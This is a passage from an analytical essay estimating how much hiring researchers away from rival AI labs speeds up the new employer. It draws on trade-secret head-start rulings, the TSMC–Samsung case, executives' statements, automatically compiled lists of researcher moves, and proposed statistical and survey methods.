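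The Ninth Circuit explained the reasoning in *Winston Research v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing* (1965). Mincom, a division of the company now called 3M, had spent four years developing a tape recorder with unusually precise timing. The project's head left in 1962 and helped found Winston Research, which hired many of the technicians who had worked on Mincom's machine. Winston built an equally precise machine in about 14 months.

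The trial judge banned Winston from using Mincom's secrets for two years, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the ban. Mincom was about to reveal its secrets anyway by selling the machine, and the appeals court explained that a legitimate competitor would then need roughly two years to develop a successful machine of its own.

Winston probably saved between about 10 and 34 months. The higher figure is the difference between Mincom's four years and Winston's 14 months. But Mincom spent much of its four years finding out which approach worked, and a competitor that could study the finished machine would not have to repeat all of that. The lower figure assumes that such a competitor would need 24 months. Winston probably saved more than 10 months because it started before Mincom's machine was on the market.

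The same adjustment matters for AI. Rivals knew which approach worked after the o1 announcement, for example, so an expert who assumed they would have needed as long as OpenAI did would exaggerate the head start.

To estimate a head start, experts commonly begin with the time the original developer took and subtract the time for whatever the defendant could have skipped. The result depends heavily on what they subtract. Suppose a lab spent 12 months building a training system, and a rival finished an equally good one 2 months after hiring the lead engineer. The lab's expert might decide that 2 months of the original work was already public. The rival would then have needed 10 months, so its head start was 8 months. The rival's expert might subtract 6 months for public work and another 3 for mistakes the rival would not have made. The rival would then have needed only 3 months, so its head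 start was 1 month. Each side pays its own expert, so their estimates are likely to differ widely.

A head start is also shorter than the full acceleration from a hire if the recruit brings useful skills as well as secrets. In the same example, suppose the rival would have needed 10 months without the engineer, and 7 months with the engineer's general skills but none of the old lab's secrets. With both, it took 2 months. The hire saved the rival 8 months, but only 5 of those came from the secrets. The other 3 came from skills the engineer was free to take, so a court would leave them out of the head start.

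Dollar damages are even harder to translate into time saved. Courts may base them on the defendant's profits or its avoided research costs. A lab that avoids $50 million of experiments may have saved months, or no time if it would have run them alongside other work.

### Liang Mong-song and Samsung's chips

A Taiwanese lawsuit led to a rare attempt to track a competitor's technology over several years. Liang Mong-song, a senior research director at the chipmaker TSMC, left in February 2009, taught at a South Korean university with close links to Samsung, and formally joined Samsung in July 2011. TSMC sued him later that year. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year.

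According to CommonWealth Magazine, a Taiwanese business publication, TSMC commissioned experts for the case to compare the physical structure of chips made by TSMC, Samsung and IBM. The experts found that the differences between Samsung's and TSMC's chips had shrunk quickly over three generations of manufacturing technology, from 45 to 28 nanometres.

A trend over three generations is better evidence than a single resemblance. The comparison with IBM also helps, because Samsung had developed earlier technology in an alliance with IBM, and a shift from IBM's designs to ones more like TSMC's requires some explanation. But TSMC chose and paid the experts. Chipmakers also buy machines from the same few suppliers and face the same physical limits, which can make their designs converge. And Samsung had developed much of the older technology in the comparison before Liang formally joined. TSMC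 suspected that he had started helping Samsung earlier, which would explain the timing but makes the date of the supposed effect uncertain.

Samsung did gain on TSMC, beginning mass production of 14-nanometre chips in early 2015, some months before TSMC produced its comparable 16-nanometre chips in volume. The structural comparison can't establish how many of those months were due to Liang, because similar chips are evidence of shared methods, not of when Samsung would have begun production without him.

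Outsiders could attempt a similar study of labs that release their models' weights, by checking whether successive models grow more like those of a recruit's former employer. TSMC's experts could buy Samsung's chips and cut them open, but outsiders can't do the equivalent for most of the prominent moves between AI labs, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on their own servers or those of their cloud providers.

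## What executives, researchers and reporters have said

Labs keep their best models on private servers, so most public claims that a hire sped up a lab are based on what people have said. Executives, former staff and reporters often know things that no outsider could find in test scores or court files, but most of them also benefit from a particular version of events. Even who moved, where and when is hard to establish.

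### How many researchers have moved

In August and September 2026, a tool from the search company Keenable produced several lists of researchers who had moved between frontier labs since January 2025. One, *Meta drew the largest share of reported frontier-lab researcher moves since 2025* (2026), has 19 moves. Another, *Meta AI's June–July 2025 raid dominates 64 frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026), has 64, although it covers only ten more days.

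Different definitions explain some of the gap. Keenable's *57 researchers changed frontier labs since 2025* (2026) includes 13 labs, some of them new startups, while Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) finds 50 moves among seven labs. The list of 64 leaves out product engineers and executives without research roles. Inconsistent dates also inflate the count in Keenable's *Meta's mid-2025 raid on OpenAI is the biggest corridor* (2026), which has 52 entries. Nine of the moves appear under two or three different months, so the true total is at most 43.

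But definitions can't explain most of the disagreement. The list of 19 draws on ten organisations, more than the list of 50 does. The counts also differ for a single route, with 5, 14 and 16 moves from OpenAI to Meta in the lists of 19, 50 and 64 respectively. The shortest list omits Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI, one of the most widely reported of 2026. It also records John Schulman as joining Thinking Machines from OpenAI, although he had left OpenAI for Anthropic six months earlier.

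The tool writes these lists automatically and Keenable does not check them, but a careful person would also struggle to get them right. In 2025, for example, two researchers named Yao Shunyu changed employers, one moving from OpenAI to Tencent and the other from Anthropic to Google DeepMind.

All the lists omit most of the moves researchers make. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on xAI's Grok models left within months of SpaceX's purchase of the company in February 2026, some because of layoffs. Most of the lists include about that many people across all labs over 20 months.

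Missing moves would distort any study that relied on such a list, because the analyst would count some labs that had hired as unaffected. If a recruit speeds up a lab by 1.8 months and half of the comparison labs made a similar hire that nobody reported, the estimated effect falls to 0.9 months.

### How long a secret lasts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking the US government to help protect American labs from Chinese industrial espionage, so he had a reason to stress how valuable the secrets are and how easily they leak. But he had also led research at OpenAI and was in a good position to know.

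His remark makes it more plausible that a recruit could help a new employer within weeks, since a few lines of code are easy to remember. The $100 million figure is harder to convert into time saved. A lab that spends $10 billion a year on research spends that much in less than four days, but a secret it could not have found quickly at any price would save it much more time than that.

Amodei's career is an example of researchers taking know-how with them when they leave. He recalled that, while at OpenAI, he and his future Anthropic co-founders were among the first to recognise that models keep improving with more computation and data. They left at the end of 2020, and by his account they had a first version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A new company could hardly have done that so quickly without experienced people. However, OpenAI had published its main results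 on the subject in 2020, and a whole founding team probably matters more to a new company than one recruit does to a lab with hundreds of researchers.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has described his company's losses to Meta in two very different ways. In June 2025 he wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. In the same memo he told them that OpenAI was revising their pay, so he was trying to persuade them to stay. In December he said publicly, in Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), that Meta had pursued many people "quite unsuccessfully" and that half of his direct reports had turned it down.

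Both statements may have been sincere. But few people report directly to Chen, and others left, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of Meta's new group. Neither statement is evidence of what Meta learned from the people who left.

Chen's description of how OpenAI works is more useful. He said that the company uses more computing power for exploratory research than for training the models it releases. Every month or two, he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, go through about 300 projects and rank them. A recruit who remembered the top of that ranking, and which projects had fallen down it, could spare a rival a good deal of exploration. (Chen was also promoting OpenAI as more original than its competitors, so he may have overstated how much it explores.)

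Chen also said that a lab can release an incremental update and get ahead of a competitor for "a couple weeks or a couple months". That fits the estimate of one to two months for a method that makes training 1.3 times as efficient, but Chen was talking about releases, not hires.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that access to a frontier lab's private information would help him about as much as seeing what outsiders will know 2.5 months from now. The lab employees he asked gave a similar answer on average, though he would like someone to do a proper survey.

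Shlegeris was estimating the value of information for making AI safe, so his figure of 2.5 months is not an estimate of acceleration. He thinks training methods are the least important part of that information. He also has many friends at the labs, and some researchers tell him things that sound like important company secrets, so inside information would be worth more to someone with fewer contacts.

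His examples are more informative about how long secrets last. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computation between a bigger model and more training text, before DeepMind published them in 2022. A recruit from DeepMind who explained the laws would have saved those labs little time, whether they had found the laws themselves or heard about them.

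OpenAI's reasoning research stayed secret for longer. It existed by November 2023, and OpenAI announced o1 about ten months later. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method. If that's true, a researcher who left OpenAI in late 2023 could have told a rival about it many months before the announcement, and OpenAI would have underestimated how much the departure mattered.

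Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cited leaks of milestones by insiders and a culture of boasting as reasons new abilities would not stay inside one company. From a leaked milestone, a rival learns that something is possible, as rivals did from the o1 announcement, but usually not how to do it. A recruit who can explain the method still helps the rival, but less than if it had known nothing.

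### Noam Shazeer's return to Google and move to OpenAI

Google rehired Shazeer in August 2024 in a deal that reportedly cost $2.7 billion. The price included a licence to the technology of his startup, Character.AI, and Google also hired some of the startup's researchers. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini.

Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026) repeats a common view that Shazeer was a key figure in helping Gemini close the gap on ChatGPT. In late 2024, Sullivan's *Noam Shazeer is back at Google* already described Google as in a strong position on his watch. He had been back for only a few months, which is hardly long enough to plan, train and release a new model.

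Google's results don't closely track Shazeer's time there. On August 1, 2024, the day before the deal became public, an experimental version of Gemini reached first place in a popular ranking of chatbots. In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which Chen conceded was "a pretty good model". But Kahn reported that by June 2026, when Shazeer left, Google's best models often ranked outside the top five. If Shazeer is credited with Google's rise, its fall in the rankings while he was still there also needs explaining. He may have sped up Google the whole time while its rivals sped up even more, but the rankings can't establish that.

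The best rival explanation is that Google's founders pushed the company to move faster. Fortune (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, credited Sergey Brin and Larry Page with helping to drive its revival. He said Brin had been programming and was deeply involved in Gemini. Hassabis had a reason to be generous, since the two founders control Google's parent company. But a report carried by Euronext in August 2026, which relies on unnamed people rather than Hassabis, also describes Brin influencing how Google trained its models and which projects received resources. If Brin did move chips to Gemini, some of the improvement that people credit to Shazeer came from extra computation.

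It is too soon to measure Shazeer's effect on OpenAI. If he started immediately in June 2026 and the first model he influenced from the beginning took seven months, as in the earlier example, it would come out around January 2027. He could have improved an earlier model's post-training, but a release in the summer or autumn of 2026 would be weak evidence of his effect.

### The researchers who returned from Thinking Machines

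When Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz went back to OpenAI in January 2026, Kahn and Goldman treated the news mainly as a setback for Thinking Machines. The claim that OpenAI hired the three to hamper a competitor's fundraising concerns harm to the startup, not faster progress at OpenAI.

The three recruits also had less to bring to OpenAI than the attention to their move might suggest. They had worked there before, so OpenAI had already had the chance to learn much of what they knew. Thinking Machines had released one product, a tool for adapting other companies' open models, and had published several pieces of research. The recruits could still have brought the results of about a year of unpublished experiments. Those results might be valuable, but the startup had no large model on the market from which outsiders could judge them.

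Zoph worked in sales at OpenAI until he left again in June, so his results there would have to be measured in sales. OpenAI's models improved in those months, as they had in the months before, and the researchers and chips the company already had are enough to explain this. Metz and Schoenholz may have contributed more to research, but they initially reported to Zoph.

Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, followed in the summer. Axios cites a report that she rejoined OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve later ones. If OpenAI's research speeds up, it will be hard to tell how much of the speedup is due to Weng and how much to better AI models that OpenAI would have had without her.

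### The AlphaFold researchers who joined Anthropic

John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues followed him. Amodei had recently said that Anthropic intended to do more in biology, and Kahn wrote that hiring Jumper was no doubt part of that plan.

Weeks later, in July, Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index. The recruits can't have been responsible, because that model came from the Fable series, which Anthropic had already released. Kahn's article about Jumper's departure mentions that US export controls had forced the company to disable it.

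Since the expected benefit is in biology, general test scores are the wrong place to look for it. An analyst could compare how much Anthropic's models gain on biology tests with how much they gain on coding tests, and then make the same comparison for another lab. Suppose that over a year Anthropic gains 12 points in biology and 7 in coding, while the other lab gains 8 and 6. The estimated effect is

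(12 − 7) − (8 − 6) = 3 points.

This method removes the effect of anything that improves both subjects equally, such as more chips, but not the effect of Anthropic's plan to do more in biology, which existed before Jumper arrived. Anthropic might have put more biology problems into its training anyway, which is the best alternative explanation for a gain on these tests.

Anthropic was also hiring many other people. According to Zeki data reported by Nolan, its research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, or roughly 8% a month. At that rate, a lab with 1,000 such employees would add about 80 in a month, and the three AlphaFold researchers would be a small share of them. Their knowledge may be unusual, but 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have now left DeepMind, and the paper has been public since 2021.

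DeepMind may also have lost less than the researchers' fame suggests. It had moved most of the paper's authors to other projects in the year before July 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites. If Jumper's team was working on something DeepMind no longer considered a priority, the departures could help Anthropic without slowing Gemini much.

### What repeat movers could reveal

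Researchers who have worked at several labs are useful for comparison because their talent stays roughly the same while their employer changes. If every lab speeds up soon after a researcher joins, the researcher is more likely to be the cause than if only one does. Medical researchers use a similar design, the crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments at different times.

Barret Zoph is the best-known example, but his jobs have been so different that his effect on research should vary between them. His months in sales could serve as a placebo test. If a method shows that he greatly accelerated OpenAI's research during that time, it is probably measuring something other than his effect.

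In a crossover trial, most drugs wear off before the patient starts the second treatment, but the methods a recruit brings to a lab remain after the recruit leaves. If the lab then keeps its pace, its staff may have learned what the recruit knew, or the recruit may never have made much difference. A slowdown would be easier to interpret, since it would suggest that the lab had depended on the recruit's own skills.

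There are also far too few repeat movers. If the date on which a lab reaches a given level again has a standard deviation of three months, the change in the gap between two labs from one period to the next has a standard deviation of 3 × √4 = 6 months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an acceleration of 1.8 months, an analyst would need about

(2.8 × 6 / 1.8)² ≈ 87 moves,

all independent of one another. If each move also slowed the old employer by 1.8 months, about 22 would be enough.

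Keenable's lists include only a few people who moved twice, and they differ on who those people are. In the list of 50 moves, only Zoph and Metz moved twice. In the list of 57, so did Ethan Knight, who spent less than a month at Meta, and Ruoming Pang, who went from Apple to Meta in July 2025 and on to OpenAI in February 2026. If those dates are right, Pang left Meta two months before it released Muse Spark, and an analyst who studied only his time there would have missed any effect he had on that release.

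### Why the stories are unreliable

Reporters are more likely to write about a hire when the new employer then does well. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 prominent hires noticeably speed up their labs, and reporters credit the recruit in 16 of those cases. Another 16 labs improve for other reasons, and reporters credit the recruit there too. Readers then see 32 success stories, half of them wrong about the recruit's effect, and hear nothing about the 64 other hires that made no noticeable difference. Any preference for success stories has a similar effect.

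Colourful details also get more coverage than informative ones. Fortune (2025) covered Chen's interview under the theme of "soup wars" because Chen had said that Mark Zuckerberg delivered homemade soup to researchers he wanted to hire. Chen's remark about how OpenAI divides its computing power is much more relevant to what those researchers might be worth.

An employer that has just paid a large sum for someone has good reason to praise the recruit. Praise may help to attract more recruits, and it may also appeal to investors in the case of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been preparing to sell shares to the public. A former employer may allege theft in court, as xAI did, but tell investors and remaining staff that the departure matters little. When Shazeer left, Google thanked him for his "meaningful contributions", a phrase that gives little indication of how much he had mattered.

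The people who know most about a recruit's effect usually say the least about it. By late June 2026, neither Shazeer nor Jumper had publicly explained why he was leaving. A recruit who announced that a method from the old lab had saved the new one three months would give the old lab strong evidence for a lawsuit. The public therefore hears a lot of general praise for recruits and almost nothing about particular methods, even if some recruits bring methods that matter. This bias can hide a real effect, whereas the preference for success stories exaggerates it.

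Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. In the same conversation where he talked about secrets, Amodei volunteered that reasoning models had come first from OpenAI, not Anthropic. That is good evidence that Anthropic was following OpenAI's lead, though it could have done so after reading the o1 announcement. Axios also reports that Amodei has worried about new recruits coming for the money rather than the mission. That is an unflattering comment for a chief executive to make about his own company's hires, but Axios got it from an unnamed source.

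People can generally report their own beliefs and motives more reliably than the effects of a hire. When Chen calls talent one of the key ingredients of a great lab, he is describing what executives believe, and the pay packages suggest they mean it. Staff can also describe how know-how spreads, for example by recalling a conversation that led their team to drop an experiment. But even Chen, who knows far more than outsiders about OpenAI's research, would have to guess how much a particular recruit had sped it up.

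A survey could collect more of what staff do know, and it could protect them from their lawyers. Each respondent would privately toss a coin before answering whether a recruit's knowledge of a former employer's work had led their team to skip an experiment in the past year. Those who got heads would answer "yes" whatever the truth, and the rest would answer honestly, so no single "yes" would be an admission. If 60% answered "yes", the true share would be about

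(0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 20%.

With 200 respondents, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. The survey would measure how often recruits save their new colleagues an experiment, and the researchers could then ask how long such experiments usually take. They would still need to find out whether running those experiments would have delayed the next model, since labs run many at once.
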